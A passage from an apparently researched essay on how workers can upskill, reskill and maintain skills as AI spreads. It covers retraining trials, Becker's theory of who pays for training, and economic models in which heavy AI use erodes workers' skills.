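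Help at the moment of decision may do more than a course beforehand. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 doctors with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, and a coloured signal for each case that combined ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The signal shows doctors where to look, which is valuable on a busy ward, but it doesn't teach them to find errors alone and could mislead them if all the models made the same mistake.

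### How long tool skills last

Estimates of how quickly skills go out of date are common but rarely reliable. Nguyen, Nguyen and Ogburn (2026), in *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling*, repeat a widely quoted claim that technical skills stay relevant for about two and a half years. They also call this figure a half-life, which means something different. If skills lost half their value every two and a half years, they would keep a quarter of it after five, whereas an average lifespan of two and a half years would leave most of them worthless by then. Neither measure distinguishes knowledge of a tool from knowledge of a field.

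Knowledge of a particular AI model probably lasts a much shorter time. The doctors who saw planted errors in the summer of 2025 used GPT-4o, and the trial with coloured signals, which appeared a year later, used ChatGPT-5.1. Lessons about where a model tends to fail go out of date fastest. An adjuster who learned that the system adds badly may keep checking every sum after a new version gets them right, leaving less time to catch the mistakes it still makes.

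Upskilling courses are hard to keep current, because writing and reviewing one can take longer than its content stays up to date. Nguyen and colleagues propose having AI draft the material and experts check it. They report that three learners who studied it passed a professional exam on AI agents. These results are evidence that the material can work, but with three learners and no comparison group, they give little indication of how often it does. Nguyen and colleagues also assessed their own material.

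Many tools may not require long courses. Agents at the software company had only a three-hour introduction to their assistant, and their output rose in the first month. An employer could repeat a session like that whenever the tool changes, with a few examples of its current mistakes, and spend most of the training time on knowledge of the job itself. An adjuster who understands fire damage can use that knowledge to check the next system's drafts too.

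## Reskilling: preparing for different work

Learning more about the job won't help the intake clerk at the invented insurance company, because that job no longer exists. The clerk has to find different work, and will probably earn less in it at first. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, a 2005 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, points out that displaced workers lose more through lower pay in their next job than through unemployment. Their old employer paid for experience that the new one may not need. How much of that experience carries over depends largely on how similar the two jobs are.

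### Near and distant occupations

Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How general is human capital?*, described German occupations by the tasks people do in them. Some skills learned on the job are specific to those tasks, and workers can use them in any occupation that involves the same tasks. They found that people who change occupation mostly move to one with similar tasks, and that the tasks are more similar when people have more experience. Task-specific skills accounted for up to 52% of wage growth.

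To measure the distance between two occupations, they list a number for each task in each occupation and compare the lists. The distance is 0 if the occupations combine tasks in the same proportions and 1 if they have no task in common. The table applies this to the clerk, with invented figures for how many hours out of every ten each occupation spends on each of four tasks.

| Task | Intake clerk | Payroll administrator | Nursing assistant |
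|---|---|---|---|
| Entering and filing records | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Calculating and checking | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Talking with people | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Physical care | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Multiplying the clerk's hours by the payroll administrator's for each task and adding the results gives 30 + 8 + 2 = 40. The length of each list is the square root of the sum of its squares, and the two lengths are about 6.63 and 6.48. Dividing 40 by both lengths gives a similarity of 0.93, and so a distance of 0.07. The same calculation for the nursing assistant gives a similarity of 0.33 and a distance of 0.67.

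Suppose the clerk earned $22 an hour, of which $6 was for experience, and that newcomers to payroll and nursing assistant jobs both earn $16. If experience carries over in proportion to the similarity between jobs, which is a simplification, the clerk would start at about $21.60 in payroll and $18 as a nursing assistant. Over a full year, the clerk would lose roughly $800 by moving to payroll and $8,000 by becoming a nursing assistant.

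Payroll seems the obvious choice for the clerk, who could retrain for it cheaply but might need to retrain again in three years. Occupations close to the clerk's involve the same kinds of tasks, so an AI system that can read and route forms can probably do a good part of them too.

Distance also leaves out formal entry requirements. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 85% of growing jobs in the United States require a credential or certification. Some of these requirements are set by law, while others are preferences that employers could drop. They also estimate that only one worker in seven could move into a growing job with little or no retraining and no loss of pay. Both estimates are model outputs from a firm that sells advice on such changes.

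### What 56 randomised trials found

Retraining is supposed to help people move into very different work. The most thorough recent test of this is a 2026 review written for Anthropic by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at the company. They combined the results of 56 randomised American studies. In these studies, researchers offer training places to some applicants at random and later compare them with the others. Because the others may find training elsewhere, the studies measure what a programme adds to what people would have done anyway.

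Anthropic reports that an offer of a place on average raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. The government gets back more than half of its money through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly break even overall. Work Shift, an American newsletter on education and work, gives slightly lower figures from the full report, about two points and $800 a year.

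These averages count everyone who was offered training, including people who dropped out or never turned up, so the effect on those who completed it was probably larger. At $1,000 a year, the gains would have to last 13 years to cover the cost of the course, even without allowing for interest.

Most participants were young or on low incomes, and they trained for about six months for jobs such as nursing aide, IT support technician or welder. A 50-year-old clerk with 25 years in insurance stands to lose more and has fewer working years to make up the loss. The review also left out apprenticeships and community colleges, which teach many adults.

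Anthropic sells AI, so it has a stake in how the public thinks about the jobs its products may eliminate. Its model Claude Opus also helped extract the programmes' features and results from the studies. But a finding that retraining works well would have suited the company better than this one. The averages are also consistent with earlier work. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), published by the Inter-American Development Bank, reviewed 40 programmes for unemployed people and found that they raised the probability of finding a job by 2.6 percentage points.

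### Programmes that start from an employer's vacancies

A small group of sector programmes has produced gains several times larger than the average. These programmes choose an industry that is short of staff, work out with its employers what recruits need to know, and place people in jobs there. In 2022, the economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues examined randomised trials of such programmes. The programmes screened applicants, taught workplace habits as well as the skills of an occupation, and helped with problems that might make people drop out. Graduates earned more mainly because they got into better-paid occupations and industries, rather than because more of them had work.

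Katz and colleagues think it mattered that the skills were certified and useful to many employers. Becker's distinction between general and firm-specific skills implies that employers have little reason to pay for general ones, so somebody else may have to.

Year Up, a full-time, year-long programme for 18-to-24-year-olds, teaches information technology and financial services. Social Programs That Work, a website that summarises trials, reports that 75% of those who got a place finished the programme. In a trial with 2,544 people in eight American cities, participants earned $8,251 (30%) more than the comparison group in the seventh year. The gain lasted too long to be just a brief advantage from having a job lined up at the end of the course.

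The trials are valid despite the screening, because researchers randomly assigned only people who had already passed it. But the programmes chose applicants for their motivation and basic skills, so the gains they produced may not extend to everyone an employer lays off.

Attempts to replicate sector programmes have often failed, according to Anthropic's summary. The WorkAdvance trial, which Katz and colleagues analysed in detail, tested one model at four American training organisations. Per Scholas, which had taught computer repair and IT support for years, produced by far the largest gains, while another produced hardly any. According to Work Shift, the review's explanation is that it can take years to build relationships with employers and learn to track which skills a region needs. More funding can't speed this up much. Year Up's results in eight cities suggest that one experienced organisation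 can run its own model in several places, but Year Up reached only a few hundred people in each. An evaluation of the Job Corps, a much larger federal programme for young people, found essentially no effect.

The gains also may not repeat, because Year Up's trial participants trained about a decade ago for fields such as IT support and financial services, which are now highly exposed to AI. A sector programme depends on picking an industry that will still be hiring when its students finish.

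### American trainees from AI-exposed jobs

Few participants in these trials were recorded as having worked in jobs that AI could affect. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) looked for people who had. They used records from programmes funded under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the law that funds most federal job training in the United States, and under the law it replaced. Everyone in these programmes can get help looking for a job, but a caseworker has to approve training.

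The researchers paired each trainee with someone who had received only job-search help. Both had left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad group of occupations, with similar AI exposure. Among the people who met these conditions, a computer picked the closest match on characteristics such as age, sex, education and location. The difference between the two people's later earnings is the estimated return to training.

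In the version that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published in August 2025, trainees from exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches. A revised version adds a year of data, through 2024, and covers 1.9 million periods of training, up from 1.6 million. Hyman and colleagues found in the revised version that returns for exposed workers rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 in 2022–2024. The abstract on the NBER's site gives these figures as about $1,000 and $3,000.

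The explanation also changed. In the first version, returns were positive mostly because of the latest years, for workers from both exposed and less exposed occupations. American employers were unusually short of staff in those years, and Hyman and colleagues suggested that a training certificate helps more when firms have to consider people they would normally reject. In the revised version, trainees from less exposed occupations did well throughout, and only those from exposed occupations saw a sharp rise in returns. The researchers now attribute that rise mainly to moves into less exposed work, and less to new courses in skills that complement AI.

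If a staff shortage produced the returns, they would shrink during mass layoffs, when governments needed them most. If moves into less exposed work produced them, they could last as long as there were enough such jobs. The evidence on whether returns shrink during layoffs is mixed. A large review by David Card and colleagues, which the 2025 version cites, suggested that training and similar programmes work better when jobs are scarce.

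Returns this large are hard to believe. A gain of $2,900 a quarter is $11,600 a year, more than Year Up achieved with carefully selected students and a full year of teaching. Matching can't account for unrecorded factors, such as a trainee's determination or a caseworker's hunch about who would do well. Hyman and colleagues point out that trainees and their matches had similar earnings before the programme, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias from these factors. The 2025 estimates also cover only 108,215 periods of training, because most records lacked occupation codes, and follow earnings for just three quarters after people left.

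Jacobs's *AI & the Retraining Challenge* describes a less encouraging evaluation of the same programmes, completed in 2019, in which one-to-one career counselling improved people's employment and earnings but the training did not. Hyman and colleagues' finding that exposed workers gained mostly by leaving exposed work is therefore more credible than the dollar amounts they report.

Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined about 23 million WIOA records from 2017 onwards and found that 27% of participants returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. They conclude that WIOA rarely moves people out of work at risk of automation. This describes the programme fairly but is a poor test of retraining, because only about 5% of participants received any. Most of the others got help finding a job, and job seekers tend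 to look for the kind of work they know.

Jacobs and Canedy scored each participant from −1 to 1, based equally on the change in their wages and the change in how routine their work was. The median was 0.01, or practically no change. Apprenticeships were associated with the best results but made up only about 2% of WIOA training. Employers usually hire apprentices before the training starts, so some of the apprentices' advantage may come from having been hired.

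### Training towards AI or away from it

In the 2025 version of their study, Hyman and colleagues also compared trainees by the occupation they were aiming for. Those aiming for occupations with high AI exposure still gained about $1,040 a quarter, but that was 29% less than the average for trainees from exposed jobs. They describe this as a penalty for choosing "AI-intensive" work.

The study defines AI-intensive occupations by how suitable their tasks are for machine learning, using ratings made in 2017. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks all rank near the top, so a cashier who trained to be an office clerk would count as having chosen AI-intensive work. The penalty is therefore good evidence against moving from one routine office job to another, but weak evidence against learning to maintain an AI system or check its output.

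The researchers also estimate that 25% to 40% of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that workers who leave them tend to find work that is both better paid and more exposed to AI than the work their matches find. Paralegals are the main example in the highest-ranked group. Autor and Thompson's argument about expertise may explain why exposure is sometimes good for workers. It also suggests that someone choosing a course should ask which tasks people will still do when the course ends.

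Retraining for jobs that AI can't do has its own risks, because those jobs are not necessarily good ones. Jacobs cites research by David Deming and colleagues suggesting that about 40% of WIOA trainees prepare for low-wage support roles, particularly in healthcare. The most common of these roles, such as nursing assistant, pay less than $25,000 a year and often don't lead to better jobs.

Longer courses can lead to better healthcare jobs, but they take time. Leung and Pei (2023) compared unemployed people in Ohio who enrolled in college with matched people who did not. The students earned less for two years, then 6% more in the third and fourth years. People who changed industry, especially to healthcare, accounted for the gains. With only two years of data, retraining would have appeared to lower earnings, and a study covering only three quarters after a short course might miss a later decline.

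This makes the clerk's choice less obvious than it seemed from the distance calculation. The payroll course is cheap but leads to work that is exposed to AI. A nursing degree leads to a well-paid occupation that AI can do less of, but it requires years of study that the clerk may not be able to afford. Becoming a nursing assistant is quick and might make sense as a way to earn money in a hospital while studying for a better job.

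### Injured workers in Denmark

Accidents provide a cleaner test than redundancies, because injured workers didn't choose to change career. Anders Humlum, Jakob Munch and Pernille Plato used Danish records to study workers who had lost physical abilities in accidents at work. Some enrolled in bachelor's degrees, usually ones that built on their experience, as a bricklayer might by studying construction management. The vocational training they had done years earlier partly determined whether they could enroll, and the researchers used this difference to estimate the effect of the degree.

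Higher education moved injured workers from disability benefits into full-time jobs. Those who retrained earned about 25% more than before the accident, and the researchers estimate that the public subsidies for retraining paid for themselves four times over. This is the strongest result in this section, and it comes from a long course that built on what people already knew. A bricklayer who can no longer lay bricks still knows what can go wrong with a wall, and so has less to learn for the new job than it might seem.

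This result may not apply to people who lose work to AI. The Danish workers had lost physical abilities and moved into office and professional jobs, which were in good supply. People whose office work AI has taken over would need to find a different kind of job, and a 55-year-old secretary can't easily become a bricklayer. Denmark also gives adult students much more generous support than most countries do. Without that support, many people couldn't pay their rent while studying for a three- or four-year degree.

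### What happened to workers who lost jobs to imports

Trade Adjustment Assistance is the closest American precedent for a programme to help people who lose their jobs to AI. Congress created it in 1962 to offer free training, income support and relocation money to workers who lost their jobs because of imports. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recounts how rarely it reached these workers. Officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in the first six years. Congress relaxed the rules in 1974, and in 1980 officials approved nearly 700,000 workers. The Reagan administration then became stricter about approvals, and the approval rate fell from 81% to below 15% within a year. The programme lapsed in 2022 and now serves only workers approved before then.

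Most evaluations of the programme found little benefit. In a much-cited 2012 evaluation, participants fell behind similar unemployed workers for the first two years, while many were training, and had almost caught up after four years. A 2011 study by Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci found no evidence that the programme improved employment overall. Participants who trained were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to find work than those who did not, but they may have been more employable to begin with.

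In 2018, Benjamin Hyman, who later led the study of AI-exposed workers, found a better comparison. Government investigators decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified, and some investigators were more lenient than others, so workers whose case went to a lenient one were more likely to get help for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. Those who got help because of this earned about $50,000 more in total over the following ten years than they would have otherwise, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade. This method deals with self-selection better than the earlier evaluations did, so the programme probably helped the people it reached. The effect includes income support as well as training, though Hyman's evidence suggests that the lasting part came from training.

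Eligibility would also be harder to prove under a version of this programme for workers affected by AI. Applicants had to show that imports had cost them their jobs, which was difficult even when a factory had closed and its products now came from abroad. AI often leaves no such evidence. If the shortfall in young workers in exposed occupations comes mainly from reduced hiring, as the payroll data suggest, the people most affected were never hired and so could not be certified as displaced.

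### Who would find it hardest to move

In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Brookings, 2026), Manning, Aguirre and colleagues estimated which workers would struggle most if AI eliminated their jobs. They scored each occupation's adaptive capacity based on its workers' savings and age, the population density of the places they live, and how well their skills transfer to growing occupations. They then compared these scores with the occupations' AI exposure.

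Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity, such as software development and law. Another 6.1 million are in occupations in the lowest quarter for adaptive capacity. They are mostly office clerks, secretaries and receptionists, and 86% of them are women. The clerk's cheapest move, to payroll clerk, would lead into another of the occupations that Manning and colleagues consider most vulnerable.

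The total depends heavily on how the researchers build the score. One version of the working paper behind the estimate, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, covers 300 occupations instead of 356 and puts the total at 3.3 million workers. Highly exposed workers still tend to be better placed to adapt under many ways of calculating the score, but the figures for particular occupations are less stable. The score also describes the typical worker in an occupation, but a 28-year-old receptionist in Chicago has better prospects than a 60-year-old one in a small town.

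The more serious limitation is that the evidence behind the score comes from people who lost their jobs while the rest of the labour market stayed much the same. Skills that transfer to a similar occupation are useful only if that occupation is hiring. If AI reduced demand for secretaries, receptionists and payroll clerks at the same time, these workers would compete for the same few openings, and even those with high scores might struggle.

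### Can a country retrain its way out?

Many economists and commentators say that retraining can't solve persistently high unemployment. Molly Kinder of Brookings, quoted in a Miami Herald opinion piece, describes retraining policy as "one of the worst-performing categories of labor market intervention". Roodman and Massenkoff's review is more measured but, according to Work Shift, still concludes that the effects of current programmes "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate".

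Suppose AI put a million people out of work and the government offered each of them an average training programme. At $13,000 a place, this would cost $13 billion. If the average effect held, 20,000 to 30,000 more of them would have jobs than without the training. Some of the others would earn more, but the great majority would be no better off. WIOA now spends about $500 million a year on training vouchers for around 200,000 people, or $2,500 each, so the training that most Americans can get costs much less than the programmes tested in the trials.

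Training more people would probably lower the average gain. Trials compare people who got a place with people who did not, so they can't show whether a graduate took a job that somebody else would have got. This hardly matters with a few hundred graduates in a city, but if 50,000 applied for the same IT support jobs, some of the gain would come from displacing other applicants.

Training also helps only when the problem is a shortage of skills. In a paper described by Work Shift, Rachel Lipson, a former adviser in the Biden administration, lists other reasons why young people might not find work. Employers and applicants may fail to find each other, there may be too few jobs, or beginners may cost more than they produce. Her distinction applies to older workers too. A course can help laid-off clerks qualify for hospital vacancies, but when there are too few jobs, it will mostly change who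 gets them.

In a model by Ramírez and colleagues, automation reduces American demand for labour by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs over a decade, while growth elsewhere adds more than 40 million. About 11 million people would have to change occupation, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on how fast employers adopt the technology. If that is roughly right, many people would need retraining, and there would be jobs for them to move into. Most forecasts of this kind have wide margins of error, and so far few firms have cut staff because of AI.

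There is therefore a strong case that current retraining programmes could not absorb a sudden, very large loss of jobs, but a much weaker one that adults can't learn new occupations. Year Up's students, the injured Danes and the workers who got Trade Adjustment Assistance from a lenient investigator all earned more for years afterwards. These programmes all took time and money, and nobody has yet shown that a government can provide both to millions of people at once. Roodman and Massenkoff recommend expanding a leading programme quickly for one group of workers and measuring the results rigorously, which would at least show how much of the earnings gain remains at the larger scale.

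Retraining is a poor choice for some people. A 60-year-old secretary who retrains for two years may have only a few years left to earn back the cost. With wage insurance, she could take the nearest available job at once, even at lower pay, and recover part of the difference. In 2009 Congress added wage insurance to Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers over 50, covering up to $10,000 of the gap between their old wage and a lower new one. Jacobs and Canedy cite a 2024 study by Hyman and colleagues suggesting that it got people back to work sooner and raised their total earnings in the long run.

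## Why the three goals compete

Someone who has lost a job can retrain full-time, but someone who still has one must fit reskilling, upskilling and practice without the AI tool around their work. The argument that these goals compete has four premises, each open to a reasonable objection: learning takes working time, an hour spent on one goal is lost to the others, the benefits go to different people at different times, and nobody knows which jobs will remain.

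### What an hour of learning costs

*Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) points out that training costs money even if the teaching is free, because the trainee could have spent the time producing something. This cost can remain even when AI frees time. If the system drafts decisions for the veteran adjuster at the invented insurance company, the company can fill the freed hours with more claims, and it probably bought the system for that purpose.

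AI also changes the effect of practice on output. Workers used to practise their skills by doing the job, but practising without AI now means getting less done. Suppose the adjuster settles four claims an hour alone and six with the system. An hour without the system then means two fewer claims settled, and an hour on a payroll course means six fewer. If the next version raises the rate to ten an hour, the losses rise to six and ten. Better tools free more time, but they also increase the output lost to each hour of learning.

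The adjuster still has time to practice. In a 40-hour week, the adjuster settles 160 claims without the system and 240 with it, or 230 after working without it for five of those hours. The company keeps most of the gain, so the objection is largely right for an employer that looks at the whole change. A manager with a weekly target, however, will notice the ten missing claims. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats this kind of practice, in which people do real tasks mainly for the experience, as a separate use of time and argues that it becomes essential as AI does more of the work.

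### Hours that serve two goals

Time spent on hard cases without AI help can serve both upskilling and skill maintenance. When the claims handler settles a disputed fire claim without the system's draft, for example, they keep up their ability to read a policy and also learn something new about fires.

Practising on hard cases maintains only the skills that those cases require. Airline pilots kept their hand-flying skills while their navigation got worse, and a claims handler who practises on fire claims may likewise forget how to spot a suspicious bicycle claim. Hard cases are also of little use to a trainee, who needs simple ones first. Once the trainee is ready for a fire claim, the handler may want the same one. Staff compete for suitable cases and for experienced colleagues' time as well as for hours.

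Reskilling overlaps with the other two goals only when the new occupation is close to the old one. Checking calculations by hand would help the intake clerk prepare for payroll work, but not for work as a nursing assistant. Payroll work is exposed to AI too, so the reskilling that fits most easily into the present job often protects the worker least.

### Who pays for a general skill

An hour of learning may benefit the worker, the current employer or the next one. In Becker's analysis of a competitive labour market, who pays for it depends on whether the skill is general or firm-specific.

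In Becker's theory, trainees pay for general training through lower wages and receive the whole return. Suppose a trainee could produce $40,000 of work this year, and that general training would cost $6,000, including lost working time, and raise the trainee's output to $50,000 next year. Any employer would then be willing to pay $50,000, so the firm that did the training has to pay that much too and can't recover its $6,000. It will therefore provide the training only if it can pay the trainee no more than $34,000 in the first year. The trainee has good reason to accept, because the higher pay lasts for years.

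An employer that trains people and then pays them less than they could earn elsewhere loses them. Becker's example was the American armed forces, which taught skills such as flying and machine repair at their own expense but paid less than civilian employers. Many people enlisted for the training and left once they had it. He reported that well over 90% of the country's commercial airline pilots had received much of their training from the military.

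Firm-specific training is different because no other employer will pay for the skill. If the firm bears the whole cost, it loses its money when the worker quits, and if the worker bears it, the worker loses the investment when dismissed. Becker concluded that the firm and the worker would share both the cost and the return, with the firm paying trained workers a little more than they could earn elsewhere so that they stay.

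Reskilling a worker for a job elsewhere is the worst case for the current employer, which would pay for the course and then lose the worker. Upskilling usually mixes general and firm-specific skills. By the same logic, an employer would pay to maintain a general skill, such as an adjuster's ability to estimate water damage, only as far as it needed that skill, for example to check the AI system's drafts. The adjuster also has reason to keep the skill because it helps in finding another job, but the employer has no reason to pay for that.

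In principle, wages can be set to share the benefits fairly, as Becker's trainee shows, but many workers can't afford a lower wage during training. Like the juniors in Garicano and Rayo's model, the beginners in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) can offer only their labour in exchange for training. A clerk with a mortgage is in a similar position, because the payments are due before training raises the clerk's earnings.

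Workers who accept lower wages in return for training also have trouble checking that they receive it. In *Beyond Becker*, Acemoglu and Pischke (1999) point out that an employer could promise training, pay a trainee's wage and then assign ordinary work. A court would struggle to judge whether the trainee had received enough advice and practice. An employer's reputation provides some protection, but outsiders rarely see how much training a firm provides.

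### Why some employers pay anyway

Many employers nevertheless pay for general skills. German apprenticeships follow a set curriculum and end in an external exam, so other employers can use and recognise the skills. Acemoglu and Pischke describe a 1991 survey in which an apprentice cost a firm almost 30,000 marks a year and produced work worth about 12,000. Some of that cost was for trainers whom the firm would have employed anyway. Acemoglu and Pischke left those trainers out and generously doubled the value of the apprentices' work, but still found that firms with more than 500 employees lost about 7,500 marks a year on each apprentice. In the United States, agencies that supplied temporary office staff taught typing and computer skills for free, without requiring people to take a job with them afterwards.

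Their explanation is that real labour markets are less competitive than Becker assumed, and that pay often rises more slowly than output as people become more skilled. Suppose an untrained worker produces $50,000 a year and earns $45,000, while a trained one produces $60,000 and earns $50,000. Training raises the firm's margin from $5,000 to $10,000, so the firm gains if the training costs less than the extra $5,000 a year is worth over the time the worker stays. If pay rose by the full $10,000, the margin would stay at $5,000 and the firm would have no reason to train anyone.

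Pay might lag behind output for several reasons. Changing jobs takes effort, so an employer can pay somewhat less than a skill is worth without losing the worker. Other employers may not know how good a worker is or what the worker has learned. A minimum wage has a similar effect for the lowest-paid workers, because a firm can raise the output of someone who produces less than the minimum without raising their pay. According to *Is wage compression a necessary condition for firm-financed general training?* (2004), firms can have reason to pay for general training even without this lag, but the lag makes the incentive stronger.

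How much employers train also depends on how often people quit. In Acemoglu and Pischke's *Why Do Firms Train?*, a labour market can settle into either frequent quitting with little training or infrequent quitting with a lot of training. Employers therefore have a reason to upskill staff they expect to keep, but this does not help a clerk who needs a job somewhere else.

AI could also weaken the incentive to train. Suppose a tool helps untrained workers most, so that they now produce $58,000 and trained workers $62,000, while neither group's pay changes. The firm then makes $13,000 on an untrained worker and $12,000 on a trained one, so it would rather not train. Pay would presumably adjust in time, but that would not restore the two years of training a beginner had already missed.

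### Caosun and Aral's model

The goals also pay off at different times. Practice without AI costs output today and protects output years from now. In *The Augmentation Trap* (2026), Michael Caosun and Sinan Aral of MIT model this choice. Someone, either the worker or a manager, decides how intensively the worker uses AI, written as u and running from 0 (not at all) to 1 (for everything). The worker's skill, S, is what they produce unaided. Output is:

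(1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u

The part before the plus sign is what the worker still produces alone, and the rest is the gain from using AI. The α gain is the same for everyone and is large for drafting reports from a template, where a senior partner gets barely more out of the tool than a new associate. The β gain grows with skill and is large for advising clients on strategy, where the tool is useful mainly to someone who knows what to ask. The γ term lowers the gain from each additional use of AI, because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

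Skill changes at a yearly rate of:

κ × (full skill × (1 − u) − S)

The number κ sets how quickly people learn and forget. When u is 0.5, a worker's skill moves towards half of its full level, whatever level it starts from.

Suppose α, β, γ and full skill are all 1, and κ is 0.3. The output formula simplifies to S + u − u², and a fully skilled worker without AI produces 1 a year. A small increase in AI use immediately raises output by 1 − 2u per unit. It also lowers skill by 0.3 a year per unit, which reduces later output until the worker relearns the lost skill. If the decision-maker discounts later losses at a rate of δ a year, the future loss per unit is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + δ). The best level of use is where the immediate gain equals that loss.

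Caosun and Aral associate a discount rate of 0.1 with a worker planning a ten-year career. At that rate, the cost is 0.75, and setting 1 − 2u equal to 0.75 gives AI use, u, of 0.125. They associate a rate of 0.33 with a manager who expects to stay three years. The cost then falls to about 0.48, so AI use rises to 0.26.

| | No AI | Worker chooses (rate 0.1) | Manager chooses (rate 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
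| AI use | 0 | 0.125 | 0.26 |
| Output at first | 1 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Time until output falls below 1 | – | 6.9 years | 4.5 years |
| Skill in the long run | 1 | 0.875 | 0.74 |
| Output in the long run | 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Total value at the worker's rate | 10 | 10.16 | 9.97 |

### Why a fully informed manager still adopts

In this example, AI keeps output above its old level for four and a half years, but the manager expects to leave after three. At the manager's discount rate, all future output is worth 3.24 with AI and 3.03 without it, so adopting is the better choice. Warning managers about skill loss wouldn't change their decision in this model, because it already assumes they know exactly how much skill the worker will lose.

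The worker would also adopt AI, but less of it. When the worker decides, the total rises from 10 to 10.16, because the early gains are worth more to the worker than the small permanent loss. When the manager decides, the total falls to 9.97. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap, in which someone else's decision leaves the worker worse off than if AI had never arrived.

With these numbers, the worker loses only 0.3% from the trap. But this total counts only output at the current job, and skill may also help the worker move to a better employer or work independently. If each unit of skill is worth an extra 0.1 a year to the worker for these reasons, the manager's choice leaves the worker about 2% worse off than without AI.

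Output doesn't always fall when skill does. If α is 1.5 instead of 1, a worker who decides alone uses three times as much AI. Skill falls to about 0.63, but output settles at 1.05, above where it started. Whether maintaining skill is worth the hours then depends on how much anyone needs the worker's unaided skill for something else, such as checking the tool.

### When workers split into skilled and dependent

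When β is below 1, the tool helps less skilled workers more, so they have more reason to use it. They lose skill as they use it, which gives them even more reason to use it. Skilled workers use it little and stay in practice. If this feedback is strong enough, workers who start below a threshold skill level eventually lose all their skill, while those who start above it reach their full potential. The threshold is higher when the decision-maker is less patient, so a trainee who would have become skilled if they chose their own AI use can end up dependent on AI under a less patient manager's policy.

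The example in the first version of the paper doesn't quite show this. It sets full skill at 5, α at 2.5, β at 0.3, γ at 1 and κ at 0.1, and workers who start with skill below about 1.67 end up with none. The equations give that threshold if the decision-maker ignores future skill completely, but the stated discount rate is 0.1. At that rate, a worker with no skill would produce output worth 25 in total by practising without AI, compared with 15 by handing everything to the tool, so a patient worker would choose to practise.

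With a stronger tool, the best choice depends on a worker's skill, even for patient workers. If α is 5, a worker with no skill produces more by handing over everything (40) than by working without AI (25), while a fully skilled worker produces more without AI (50) than by handing over everything (47.5). Dependence is then the beginner's most productive choice, as long as the beginner's skill matters only for this output.

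### How far to trust the model

Caosun and Aral assume that using AI always displaces practice and never teaches anything. That is too pessimistic for the customer-support agents who stayed faster when their AI assistant broke down, or for Go professionals who study with AI programs. Their model also has only one skill, so a programmer who writes less code but becomes better at designing systems would count as less skilled.

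The model is also too simple in ways that may make AI look better than it is. In the model, people learn and forget at the same speed, and a worker who stops using AI recovers half of any lost skill in about 2.3 years. Nobody has measured κ for office work, or α and β for any particular tool. The numbers therefore show that the trap is possible, but not how common it is.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), by Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, reaches a similar result with a different model, in which workers choose how hard to try. For any given level of skill, more help from AI raises output. But workers then make less effort, which gradually lowers their skill, and output can end up lower than before, even without an impatient manager. Whether output falls depends on how strongly AI affects skill compared with how much it adds to output directly.

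Both models treat the AI tool as fixed. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff and lets AI take over more of the work each year. At first, the firm needs fewer juniors. Later, as AI covers more work that used to take experience, juniors with AI replace some seniors at about a third of the cost. But juniors can become senior only by practising on work that AI doesn't cover, and there is less of that work each year.

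In the main simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032, then loses the equivalent of 1.5% of its work by 2035 and 9% by 2050. This delay would make skill maintenance and training easy to postpone. The dates are not reliable forecasts, because Catrinescu set the pace of adoption in advance and describes the speed at which AI absorbs expert judgement as the model's least certain number.

### Whom a firm keeps practising

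A firm that does pay for practice has to decide who gets it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models workers who are less productive than the AI system when it works but have to take over when it fails. Keeping these workers involved lowers output now but builds skill for later.

If workers can't leave, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, because it only needs someone competent enough to step in. In the model, workers furthest below the AI's level learn the most from each hour, and they are cheaper to employ. In one of the paper's examples, the AI gets half of the work right when it functions, so its level is 0.5. The firm aims to bring workers to about 0.25. It keeps anyone below about 0.22 fully involved, gives partial practice to those between about 0.22 and 0.29, and lets people above that lose some skill, because they will still be competent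 enough.

Worker mobility can reverse this. Singh and colleagues consider two identical firms that pay the same wage for the same skill, so a firm can attract people only by offering a job that teaches them more. Firms may then give the most practice to workers just below the AI's level and the least to trainees, who are furthest behind. Workers just below the AI's level produce more than trainees while they practise, and extra skill raises their future pay most, so they care more about getting it.

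If workers pay little attention to what a job teaches, both firms invest less than a firm whose workers can't leave, as Becker's theory predicts. One firm may also free-ride on the other. In another of the paper's examples, one firm keeps its workers fully involved, the other doesn't involve its workers at all, and skilled workers later move between them. The firm that provided no practice earns 7.73 per worker, compared with 7.47 for the one that did.

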